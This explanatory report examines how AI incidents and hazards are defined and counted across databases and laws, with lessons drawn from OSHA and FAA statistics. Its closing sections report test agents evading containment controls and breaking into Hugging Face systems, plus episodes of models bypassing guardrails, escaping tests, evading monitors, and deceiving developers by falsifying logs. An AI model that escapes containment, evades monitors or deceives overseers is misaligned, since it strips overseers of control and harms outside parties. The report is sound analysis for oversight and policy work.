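Whether a wrong chatbot answer counts depends largely on its subject. A wrong release date for a film could hardly lead to harm, while a wrong dose of a heart drug plausibly could. The OECD's definition doesn't set a probability for "plausibly", so two careful people could disagree about thousands of such answers. In practice, AIM would miss nearly all of them because it draws its events from the news.

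The last two cases are easier to classify under the OECD's definitions. Perset and Aranda write that hazards may be present at any stage of an AI system's life, so the definitions cover results from before release. They also include AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. That condition excludes very little, and a weakness shown only in a paper would normally meet it.

AIAAIC's rules leave three cases open for the same reason. A robot that shuts down, a payment that doesn't go through and an alarming test result could all cause harm, but it is unclear whether any of them counts as a disruption, a loss, an emergency or a crisis.

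### Tests and unreleased systems

California's exception for tests applies only to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer, and only when the deception occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

If researchers build a fake office network to see whether a model will switch off its monitoring and lie about it, and the model does, the developer doesn't have to report it. The developer would have to report the same behaviour if it happened while the model was writing software for the company's engineers and showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

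The statute leaves open a case between these examples, in which a model taking an ordinary test of its chemistry knowledge falsifies its logs to hide how it got the answers. The researchers did not design the test to elicit deception, so on a literal reading the exception does not apply. A developer could argue that the exception still applies because its safety testing as a whole is partly meant to catch such behaviour. The statute defines neither "evaluation" nor "materially increased", and the developer is the first to decide what both mean.

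If a model gives a tester usable instructions for a biological weapon, the result is not a critical safety incident, because the model has not caused harm or deceived its developer. Deceiving a customer or an outside evaluator would not count as deceiving the developer.

The other three kinds of incident have no exception for tests. If an agent escaped from a test and someone was injured as a result, the developer would have to report a loss of control. If the agent instead broke into another company's computers and did a few million dollars' worth of damage, but nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The damage alone would be far below the $1 billion threshold.

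Under California's SB 53, it makes little difference whether the developer has released the model. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation, but the definition of a critical safety incident does not use the term. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The size of the training run may be a more important limit. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it may not cover a model that misbehaves during training before reaching that number.

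The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the final RAISE Act, has the same exception for tests and raises the same question about internal use. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models, so an event during that research might not count even if the same event at a company would.

A larger difference between the two states is how certain a developer must be before it has to report an incident. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery and, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened. If both states counted the reports they received, New York's count could be higher for the same events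 because it would include suspicions that later proved wrong.

The AI Act deals with tests mainly through Article 2, which excludes from its scope research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, such as trying a recruitment system on actual applicants, and Article 60 requires companies to report serious incidents they identify during such trials.

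Under these rules, even a serious injury may not count if it happens before launch. If a warehouse robot crushed an engineer's hand in its maker's laboratory a month before launch, the AI Act's reporting duty would not apply, although workplace safety laws would. The injury would be an AI incident under the OECD's definition, which explicitly covers development, and it could also enter AIID if someone made it public. A dangerous test result with no injury would not be reportable under the AI Act either, because it would be outside the Act's scope and would not meet its definition of a serious incident.

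The Act's definition of putting a system "into service" includes supplying it for the company's own use, so an employer that builds a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants has put that tool into service.

The Act is less clear about general-purpose models. Under one of its recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, the duties for such models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception may or may not cover an AI agent that writes code inside an AI company, since the agent helps to build what the company sells.

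### The case for counting only realised harm

Realised harm is easier to verify than a near miss. An injured person usually has medical records, and a company that has lost money can show its accounts. Verifying a near miss means judging what would have happened if, for example, a worker had not reached a switch in time, and investigators can disagree about that even when they agree on what did happen.

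This matters more for a law than for a database. An AIID editor who misjudges a near miss can correct the entry, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that a legal definition determines what companies must do and what they are liable for. Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Developers therefore need to know which events they have to report and when the 72 hours begin.

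Wider rules also produce more reports, which Sidhu and colleagues warn could burden both companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read each one. California's legislators moved towards a narrower rule while debating SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change to the bill limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm".

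Rules that require harm still leave room for judgement. An official applying the AI Act has to decide whether an AI system "indirectly" led to a death, or whether a disruption was serious and irreversible. The rights category may be the hardest to judge, because it can require a legal argument about whether anyone breached an obligation. Deaths, injuries and financial losses are much easier to verify than the other harms on these lists.

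Another drawback of a narrow rule with a very high threshold is that the first three kinds of critical safety incident may produce a count of zero for years. As the rule of three shows, forecasters could learn little from a few years of zeros about the risk of the disasters that the law is meant to help prevent. Only the fourth kind could give a warning before anyone is hurt. It also best fits the legislature's stated purpose, since the findings at the start of SB 53 describe incident reports as a way to monitor dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

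### The case for a wider rule

People who favour a wider rule want to learn from events before anyone is injured. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out what a mandatory reporting scheme should collect. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase count near misses as well as harms as "AI incidents" and argue that reporting should be mandatory for all of them, whatever their severity. Reports would include technical data about the system and the circumstances of the event, which are as useful to an engineer after a near miss as after an injury.

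Dixon and Frase would combine mandatory reporting with voluntary reports and reports from the public. The voluntary channel partly answers the worry about burden and liability, because a law could require companies to report serious harms and leave near misses to that channel. But their proposal would also require companies to report near misses, and it would be hard to prove that a company knew of one and failed to report it.

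A second reason is that harms which look insignificant one at a time can be severe in aggregate, an argument Sidhu and colleagues cite from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues. A benefits system that wrongly delays thousands of small payments, for example, might never cause a "serious" incident. This is an argument for lowering the severity threshold but not for including near misses, and a legislator could accept either change without the other.

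AIID's editors also collect issues. When they introduced the category, they explained on the AI Incident Database website that people can learn from many issues and stop them from becoming incidents. But they keep issues separate from incidents, so a large number of papers about theoretical weaknesses doesn't raise the incident total.

The case for a wider rule gives a convincing reason to collect near misses, but a weaker one to add them to the number of harms. An engineer who wants to fix a robot can learn from a near miss even if it is counted separately from injuries. Combining the two in one total makes it harder to tell whether robots are injuring more people than last year.

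### Separate labels

The OECD collects both incidents and hazards and labels them separately. Perset and Aranda intend the labels to let each country decide which ones to address. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose a standard report that keeps both definitions and has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They urge countries to agree on a format before setting up their own schemes, because aligning the schemes afterwards would be costly.

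For statistics, the main advantage is that no one has to choose between a narrow and a wide rule in advance. A researcher can count only incidents or add the hazards, and apply the same choice to every year. If a record has only a single total, a conversion factor can't reliably convert it from one rule to the other, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Neither the OECD's two labels nor AIID's isolate near misses. Suppose a year has 100 harms, 30 near misses and 70 other hazards, such as weaknesses shown only in papers. Editors using the OECD's definitions would record 100 incidents and 100 hazards, while editors using AIID's would record 130 incidents and 70 issues. A forecaster could find the number of near misses by subtracting 100 from 130, but only if both sets of editors had found the same events. AIID and AIM differ in size by a factor of more than six, so subtracting one real total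 from the other would be meaningless.

A third label for near misses would solve this problem. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* already offers something close to it by separating harm that occurred from harm that may occur, so that analysts can track the first and still study the second. AIID includes classifications based on this framework, but Sidhu and colleagues note that no such scheme covers the whole database, so researchers can't yet use it to divide AIID's total into harms and near harms.

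Without such labels, a study meant to count only harm can include near misses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into a set of 1,901 incidents and, like the OECD, defines an incident as an event that leads to harm. For events that appear only in AIM, a language model checks that harm occurred and rejects hazards. Entries from AIID and AIAAIC don't go through this check, although both databases accept near misses. If a worker stopped a robot just before it caused harm, the event could therefore enter the combined set through AIID, but it would be left out if only AIM had recorded it.

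## What happens to a series when the rule changes

Editors and legislators revise their definitions, so a forecaster who compares this year's total with one from five years ago may be using figures counted under different rules. Statisticians call a jump or drop caused by such a revision a break in series. AI incident records are young, so the best evidence of how much a revision can change a total comes from older statistics on workplace injuries and runway safety.

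### Workplace injuries in the United States

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which injuries and illnesses employers must enter in their logs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects the logs of a large sample of workplaces each year and estimates national totals from them. When OSHA changes its rule, the BLS statistics change too.

*Occupational injury and illness* (Wiatrowski, 2004) describes how a new OSHA rule, which took effect on 1 January 2002, removed some injuries from the count and added others. Employers no longer had to record a cut because it was treated with a butterfly bandage, which the new rule reclassified from medical treatment to first aid. An injury that recurred after more than 30 days had been a new case, but the new rule let employers treat it as part of the old one. Needle sticks had counted only if they led to medical treatment,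 and now they counted whenever the needle might have carried another person's blood.

| Year | OSHA rule | Recorded cases | Change from year before | Cases per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Old | 5.65 million | −1.0% | 6.1 |
| 2001 | Old | 5.22 million | −7.7% | 5.7 |
| 2002 | New | 4.7 million | about −10% | 5.3 |

By then, recorded cases had been falling for years, from 6.8 million in 1992. In a 2007 summary of their findings on The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the researchers Friedman and Forst attributed 2 million of the 2.4 million drop between 1992 and 2003, or 83%, to changes in record-keeping.

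The analysis used join-point regression, which fits connected straight lines to the logarithm of the yearly counts. The software selects the years in which the slope changes and keeps a change only if it is unlikely to be due to chance. It found two changes: recorded cases fell by 0.5% a year from 1992 to 1994, by 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2000, and by 8.3% a year from 2001 to 2003.

Friedman and Forst linked the later bend to the new rule, which in 2002 changed which injuries counted. They linked the earlier bend to 1995, when OSHA began to collect logs mainly by post or electronically. They argued that employers then expected fewer on-site checks and reported a smaller share of injuries.

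They reached 83% by assuming that the 0.5% yearly decline would otherwise have continued. That decline would have removed about 408,000 cases by 2003, and they attributed the rest of the drop, 2 million cases, to the two changes.

This calculation depends heavily on the trend in the first three years. With so few data points, the 95% confidence interval for that trend ran from a fall of about 3% a year to a rise of about 2%. A steady fall of 3% a year would by itself have removed more than 1.9 million cases by 2003, leaving less than a fifth of the decline for OSHA's changes to explain. If cases had instead been rising by 2% a year, the changes would have to explain more than the whole decline.

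It is also unclear when the new rule took effect. Friedman and Forst treated 2001 as the first year under the new rule, because employers submit each year's cases early in the following year. But Wiatrowski writes that the old series ended with the 2001 data and that employers recorded cases under the new rule throughout 2002. If he is right, the 7.7% fall in 2001 happened under the old rule, in a year of recession.

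Taking exposure into account makes a break in 2002 harder to see. The number of cases per 100 full-time workers fell by 0.4 between 2000 and 2001, when employers used the old rule in both years, and by another 0.4 in 2002, when the rule changed. In manufacturing, the rate fell by 0.9 both times. Friedman and Forst tested the overall rate and found a significant change in its trend in 1995 but not in 2001. They preferred raw counts because they believed undercounting biased the rates, but undercounting would change a rate's trend only if the undercount itself changed over time.

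The new rule may have affected the rate even though the rate stayed smooth. Safety may have stopped improving in 2002 while the parts of the rule that count fewer injuries kept the recorded rate falling, or those parts may have largely offset the parts that count more. Hospitals reported more injuries in 2002 than in 2001 and overtook restaurants and bars as the industry with the most. Wiatrowski suggests that the rule on needle sticks may be one reason.

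Comparisons with other data support different conclusions. Friedman and Forst noted that emergency departments treated about 3.3 million work injuries in 1996 and 3.4 million in 2003, which doesn't look like a steep decline. John Ruser, who used to run the BLS injury statistics, argued the opposite in an interview published in Paduda (2018), *Workers’ comp claims, OSHA reportables, and why both are dropping*. He compared the rate of US injuries that kept people off work for at least three days with the rate in 15 EU countries for absences of at least four days. By 2014 the US rate had fallen to 54% of its 1998 level and the European rate to 49%. OSHA's rules don't apply in Europe, so they can't explain the decline there.

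Ruser's comparison is good evidence that serious injuries really became rarer. It can't settle the argument about the total, because it starts after the 1995 change and leaves out the minor cases that a rule about bandages affects most. Even his measure may contain a break, because in 2002 OSHA switched from counting lost workdays to counting calendar days. An injury on a Friday with a return to work on Tuesday then counted as three days away instead of one. That change would have added cases to the US series and made the decline look smaller than it was.

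Ruser also described a study in Washington State that compared the BLS survey with compensation claims. The study found that underreporting decreased from 2002 to 2006 and increased from 2007 to 2011, while the estimated true number of injuries fell over the whole decade.

The dispute reached Congress in 2008, when a lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce told a House hearing that the falling rates were substantially reliable, citing an OSHA audit that found employers' records to be about 95% accurate. Such an audit checks whether employers followed the rule in force. Even if every employer had followed both the old and new rules perfectly and the audits had found no errors, the rule change could still have caused a break in the series.

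A doctors' organisation told the same hearing that some employers had asked for adhesive strips instead of stitches to keep an injury out of the log. A counting rule can change how people behave as well as what they record, and reclassifying old records cannot undo that effect.

OSHA's changes probably lowered the recorded total, but 83% looks too high, and the true share can no longer be determined. BLS's notice, *Recordkeeping changes affect the Occupational Injury and Illness data*, warns that the 2002 estimates are not comparable with earlier ones and that the survey could not measure the effect of the revision.

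### Runway incursions

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handled a change of definition better. Before October 2007, it counted an event as a runway incursion only if an aircraft was in potential conflict with whatever was on the runway. If a van drove onto an empty runway by mistake, the FAA called it a "surface incident". That October, at the start of fiscal year 2008, it adopted the definition of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Any unauthorised intrusion onto a runway now counted, with or without an aircraft nearby (FAA, 2008). The FAA's notice to its staff covers the "incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person".

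The total under the new definition therefore included events that the old one left out, as the FAA (2009) pointed out a year later. Someone who compared total incursions in fiscal 2007 and fiscal 2008 would have mistaken newly counted events, such as the van on the empty runway, for a new danger.

The most serious incursions, categories A and B, kept their definition, according to AIN's *Washington report new runway incursion rules* (2007). These are the events in which aircraft narrowly avoided a collision or came close to one. Their numbers can be compared across the change:

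| Fiscal year | Definition of an incursion | Serious incursions (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 53 |
| 2006 | Old | 31 |
| 2007 | Old | 24 |
| 2008 | New | 25 |
| 2009 | New | 12 |

The figures for 2007 come from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2008), and those for 2008 and 2009 come from *Runway incursions down by 50%* (Wood, 2009). The FAA's *Runway Safety* page reported that serious incursions fell by more than 63% from fiscal 2000 to fiscal 2008, and the wider definition did not distort that comparison.

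The count in a stable category still depends on exposure. With two weeks of fiscal 2008 left, GAO counted 23 serious incursions, one fewer than in all of the previous year, but found that the rate per million take-offs and landings had risen. Stable categories also tend to be small, so their counts are sensitive to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap as wide as the one between 25 and 12 would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

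The FAA also kept tracking every type of event it had tracked before, so analysts could move old surface incidents into the wider category and recalculate earlier totals under the new definition. AIN reports that countries had used at least 20 different definitions before ICAO's, so the change also made international comparisons easier. Advocates of a common definition of an AI incident hope for the same benefit, but they would face the same break in the records of every country that adopted it.

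### Changes to the AI Incident Database

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have never worked from a fixed rule. *Defining an "AI Incident"* calls the database's criteria "adaptive" and describes a growing set of rules for accepting or rejecting reports. When the database opened in November 2020, the editors used an initial definition and criteria that Zachary Arnold of CSET had contributed to.

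Two years later, reports that did not meet the criteria had piled up in the review queue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for them, called "issues". The idea came from computer security, where known software weaknesses are listed separately from the break-ins that exploit them. By December 2022, McGregor and colleagues had made the issue reports searchable on AIID's website. One of their examples was an article that discussed new risks from AI and deepfakes in online relationships but did not describe a specific case.

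The second tier gave editors a place for material they would otherwise have rejected or left waiting. It was not meant to change what counts as an incident, but it may have affected decisions about borderline cases. McGregor and colleagues describe at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, which editors were holding until someone documented a misidentification. The editors could instead have decided that the system's existence already harmed people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination, and opened an incident. Once they could list such reports as issues, editors had less reason to stretch the definition of an incident to keep them. If that made editors stricter, the second tier slightly slowed the growth of the incident count.

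The same paper introduced "variants", a way to attach repeated events to an existing incident. That affects how many entries a series of similar harms produces.

In 2022 an incident was defined as an alleged harm or near-harm event in which an AI system was implicated. The current definition adds the words "to people, property, or the environment". Taken literally, this excludes harm to an election or a court, but in practice it probably excludes very little. Atherton and McGregor list institutional and political harm, damage to reputation and interference with civil liberties among the harms that qualify. The definition of an issue used to mention only harm and now also includes near harm, but that change can't directly add to the number of incidents.

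Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, is much longer than the original, but most of the changes that Atherton and McGregor list do not affect the count. Examples are the instructions to write titles that make sense to someone who hasn't read the news story and to preserve the wording of sources. The default exclusions, such as benchmark failures and proof-of-concept attacks, are not on the list of changes, which suggests that editors already applied them.

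| Change at AIID | Effect on the incident total |
|---|---|
| Separate tier for issues (2022) | None intended; may have made editors stricter in borderline cases |
| "To people, property, or the environment" added to the definition of an incident | Probably none, because the list of harms remains broad |
| Near harm added to the definition of an issue | None directly |
| Explicit rule that a campaign and an event within it can both be incidents (version 2) | Can raise the total |
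| New standard terms for types of system, user and harm (version 2) | None on the total, but changes counts by category |

Only the rule on campaigns clearly allows more entries for the same events. If a propaganda operation includes a fake video of a minister that has its own date, victim and consequences, editors can open one incident for the operation and another for the video. Atherton and McGregor describe version 2 as incorporating existing practice, so some editors may have done this before October 2026, and researchers can't assume that the change began with the new guide.

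Such a change would be hard to spot in AIID's yearly totals anyway. OSHA's rule applied to injuries from a certain date, whereas AIID's new guide applies to entries that editors create or actively revise from a certain date. The usual charts sort incidents by when they happened, so a revision spreads over several past years instead of producing a clear step in one. For example, an editor who adds a 2025 event in November 2026 will use version 2, although most of the other entries for 2025 were written before it existed.

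Counts by category are more vulnerable to rule changes. The new vocabulary includes "AI agent systems", for systems that carry out consequential tasks in several steps through tools or delegated authority. New incidents should carry a tag for the type of system whenever the evidence supports one, but an editor who opens an old entry for another reason doesn't have to research its missing tags. A count by this tag could therefore show a rise in agent incidents partly because nobody had tagged the earlier ones. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging duplicate names can also change the totals for a company or a type of system without any new event.

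### Changes to the OECD's monitor

AIM has changed more abruptly than AIID. In May 2024 the OECD published its definitions of an AI incident and an AI hazard. In November 2024 it began using language models to select and classify news events according to those definitions, replacing the "traditional machine learning techniques" it had used before. The AI Incidents Monitor is now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

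If a file downloaded before the name change labels every entry an incident, some of those entries may be hazards under the current definitions. Comparing the file's total with today's incidents alone would then understate growth, and adding today's hazards to the comparison could overstate it.

The change of software may matter more than the definitions. Suppose 970 of the roughly 1,000 events AIM's models examine each day are irrelevant. If one classifier wrongly accepts 0.5% of those and its replacement accepts 1.5%, the monitor records about ten more false entries a day. That could increase the total by a third or more, even if the news and the written definitions stayed the same. A replacement that wrongly accepted fewer events would lower the total.

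The current method uses three OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Each time the OECD replaces one with a newer model, the change could cause another small break in the series, even if the instructions stay the same.

The OECD is now applying the new method to entries from before November 2024. This should make the labels more consistent and may remove old entries that were never relevant. But the OECD describes it as work on incidents and hazards that the monitor had already collected, so events that the earlier software missed would still be missing unless someone also searched the old news again. If the earlier software missed a larger share of events than the current software does, counts for the early years will stay too low and growth will look too fast, even after every entry is relabelled.

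Until that work is finished, the series mixes counts from the old and new methods. Stanford HAI's monthly chart of AIM incidents runs from 2020 to January 2026, so it includes both. Some of its steep increase could come from the new method, but we can't tell how much from the chart alone, because generative AI and news about it were also spreading quickly.

The OECD's methodology page can confuse readers because it gives an average of around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 a day in another. These rates amount to about 3,700 and 11,000 entries a year. AIM's totals for spring and early December 2026 imply a rate between the two, roughly 18 to 27 new entries a day, depending on the date of the spring count.

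The lower figure may be out of date. Or it may cover incidents alone, since Stanford HAI's average of 326 incidents a month is about 11 a day, but the page gives both figures for incidents and hazards combined. Forecasters should use the dated entries in the record instead of either average.

### Changes of source and of threshold

A series can also break when its publisher switches databases. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index "continues to rely on AIID" as its primary source of incidents, but an early edition appears to have used AIAAIC's repository, which also collects controversies. The 2026 chart avoids this problem because it uses AIID data for every year since 2012. A series built by taking one figure from each edition's summary could start with AIAAIC's scope and end with AIID's.

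Official counts can also shift when a regulator changes a reporting threshold. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) orders companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and it amended the thresholds in 2023 and 2025. If a regulator stops requiring reports of minor collisions, the number of reported crashes may drop even in a year when injuries increase.

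For crash reports, the natural solution is to use a category that stays the same throughout, as the FAA did with serious incursions. A researcher could keep only the crashes that every version of the order would have required companies to report. This works only if every report describes the damage and injuries well enough to apply the strictest threshold. It also discards some data, but the remaining crashes are all counted under a single rule.

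### Repairing a broken series

The most direct way to measure a break is to count one period under both rules. Suppose a record has 100 entries in year 1 and 110 in year 2 under the old rule. The editors also count year 2 under a new, wider rule and find 165. In year 3 they use only the new rule and find 180.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 100 | 110 | not counted |
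| New rule | not counted | 165 | 180 |

If year 2 had not been counted under both rules, the series would appear to rise 80%, from 100 to 180. With both counts, we can calculate growth within each rule and multiply the results. The old-rule count grew by a factor of 1.10 and the new-rule count by 180/165, or about 1.09, so the joined series grew by 20%. It shows growth under the old rule up to year 2 and under the new rule from then on. It doesn't show how the events added by the new rule grew between years 1 and 2, because nobody counted them in year 1. As with any conversion factor, this matters if the mix of events was changing.

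BLS could not have collected 2002 data under both the old and new rules because, as Wiatrowski explains, employers were following the new rule all year. OSHA could have asked a small sample of employers to keep two logs for a year, one under each rule, but only before the change took effect.

Counting the same period under both rules should take little work for AIM. The OECD could still run the old and new software on the same month of news and publish both totals, if it has kept the old software and the articles. It could also publish how many of the old entries the new method keeps, relabels as hazards or rejects. The OECD reports neither comparison on its methodology page. AIID would need people to do the comparison. Two groups of editors could judge the same few hundred submissions, one using the original guide and the other version 2. Atherton and McGregor don't report such a test.

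When there is no double count, researchers can estimate the break from the shape of the series. One common model is:

count = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × after + *d* × years since the change

Here "after" is 0 before the new rule and 1 from then on, *b* is the old trend, *c* is the sudden jump and *d* is the change in slope. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*, a study of injury statistics in Türkiye, uses a version of this model and estimates that the law immediately raised recorded injuries by 584 per 100,000 workers (95% confidence interval 393 to 775). The recorded rate had been falling by about 65 a year before the law and rose by about 258 a year afterwards.

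A safety law is unlikely to have caused a wave of accidents, so better reporting is the more natural explanation for the jump. The continued rise is harder to interpret. By 2024 the recorded rate was almost seven times as high as in 2012. Reporting could have kept improving throughout, but real changes in workplace risks could also have contributed. The model's estimate of the rule's effect also includes the effects of anything else that began at the same time. In Friedman and Forst's study, this means the recession of 2001. In a similar study of AIM, it would mean the spread of generative AI around November 2024.

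Recoding old entries is often better than estimating the break, since it replaces the old count with one made under the new rule. Editors can apply a narrower rule by removing entries that no longer qualify, but a wider rule requires the events that the old rule excluded, which they can't recover from their own files if they didn't keep them. The FAA could recode because it had kept its surface incidents. AIID's list of issues can serve the same purpose. If its editors later decided to count exposed but unexploited weaknesses as incidents, the list would already include many of the old examples.

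Of the two AI databases, only AIM has a general recoding under way. AIID's guide allows broad changes to old entries only as planned projects with a defined scope, a consistent rule and a record of changes that others can recover. Errors that distort counts, such as two active records for the same company, take priority. This policy protects the archive from casual edits but leaves entries from different periods under somewhat different standards.

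Dated snapshots let researchers find a break in a series, though they don't repair it. A researcher who has copies of AIID from September and December 2026 can list every entry that editors added, removed or retagged in between. On the live website alone, a corrected entry looks the same as one that never changed. AIID offers its complete database for download, and Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date of the export. They also recommend checking important findings against the live site, because an export may be out of date.

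The OECD's methodology page doesn't mention dated copies of AIM, so forecasters who rely on AIM should save the data they use, along with the search filters and the date. Otherwise, once the OECD finishes recoding the earlier years, they may be unable to tell whether a forecast failed because the world changed or because the historical data did.

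## How failures in testing are counted

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI agents had escaped their tests and got into other people's computers. Most people would readily have called these events incidents if the agents had been working for a customer. But the agents were being evaluated, and some ran on undeployed systems, so the written rules conflict on whether the events count as incidents.

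### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a highly capable internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

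On 8 July, agents running on these models got around the controls and reached the public internet to look for help with their test tasks. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of its production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 agent actions recovered from the records.

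Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and announced the link on 21 July.

An editor could ignore the incidents that preceded the breach, treat them as part of it or count them separately. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried and failed to get onto the internet to open files it needed. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research used other people's leaked credentials on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during a test, but the staff on call decided the test did not have to stop, as Axios'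 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. In early July, agents overloaded an internal service until it went offline. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

### How each system treated it

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This is consistent with the statute's high thresholds for harm, and the officials presumably did not think the agents' behaviour met its definition of deceiving the developer either.

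California did act on the breach, however. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. By early October, California had issued a subpoena (Abdullahi, 2026, *California Subpoenas OpenAI Over AI Cybersecurity Risks*). On 16 November, it sued OpenAI under its law against unfair and unlawful business practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A count of only mandatory incident reports would therefore omit an event serious enough for the state to sue over.

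The AI Incident Database's (AIID's) *Incident 1604* covers the whole breach in one entry, dated 11 July, with 12 reports attached. By default, AIID's editors exclude failures that stay inside testing, but this one spread beyond it, so it counted whether or not OpenAI had released the models. The editors also opened entry 1633 for a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the institute found no evidence of harm, and that a software maintainer had rejected code from one of the agents. The maintainer's refusal came from outside the system, so the event fits AIID's definition of near harm.

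AIM's software recorded the Hugging Face breach at least seven times between 20 July and 23 August. The first of these entries, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared before anyone had named OpenAI, and the last combined the breach with escapes at Meta and Anthropic. The language model labelled OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) an incident on the grounds that the break-in was a disruption of critical infrastructure. It applied the label even though the break-in had begun in a test.

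### The European research exemption

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Whether it had to is disputed. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not cover the tests because it exempts research and testing before release. By then, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission evidently thinks it has a case, but opening an investigation would not settle what the exemption covers.

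The lawyers' argument is strongest for the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), implies that it was, since it describes only the other model as "pre-release". The Commission could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did act on real computers, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world trial, and the phrase seems to refer to planned trials.

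Even if the Act applies, the breach may not be a "serious incident". Nobody was hurt, and a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. Lawyers would have to argue that stolen code and credentials amount to serious harm to property, or that the breach infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights.

If the exemption covers these pre-release tests, even a much worse break-in during one would stay out of the EU's count. If it doesn't, companies will probably report more incidents, and the count will rise even if the agents behave no differently.

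### From none to tens of thousands

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes from recent months. Mills's sources said the models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping from test environments and trying to get around monitors. Some episodes happened in real use and others in internal tests, and in some of those tests the companies were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. The total included failed attempts, and most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

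California's lawsuit gives much smaller numbers, which cover only OpenAI. According to Smalley, the state alleges that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

| What someone counted in 2026 | Number |
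|---|---|
| Mandatory reports in California about the Hugging Face breach | 0 |
| AIID entries for agents that reached outside systems from tests by OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI | At least 4 |
| Incidents that OpenAI disclosed publicly, according to California | 27 |
| Times OpenAI lost control of agents in testing, according to California | More than 80 |
| Episodes under examination, according to Axios's sources | Tens of thousands |

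These figures do not cover exactly the same months or companies, but most of the difference comes from the rules for what counts. The largest figure includes any problematic step, even one that failed and affected nobody. AIID's editors include an incident only if it caused harm or nearly did. California's reporting law counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt, so more than 80 such incidents could lead to no mandatory reports if nobody was hurt.

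The gap between 80 and 27 probably has a different cause. If the state is right, both numbers cover broadly the same kind of event, and the smaller one depends on what OpenAI chose to make public, so changing the definition of an incident would not close the gap.

Tens of thousands of episodes do not necessarily mean that the companies had lost control of their models. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. With 500,000 runs, a failure rate of 2% would produce 10,000 failures.

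### What drives the number of test failures

If a counting rule admits test failures, the number that reach the record is:

test runs × failures per run × share noticed × share disclosed

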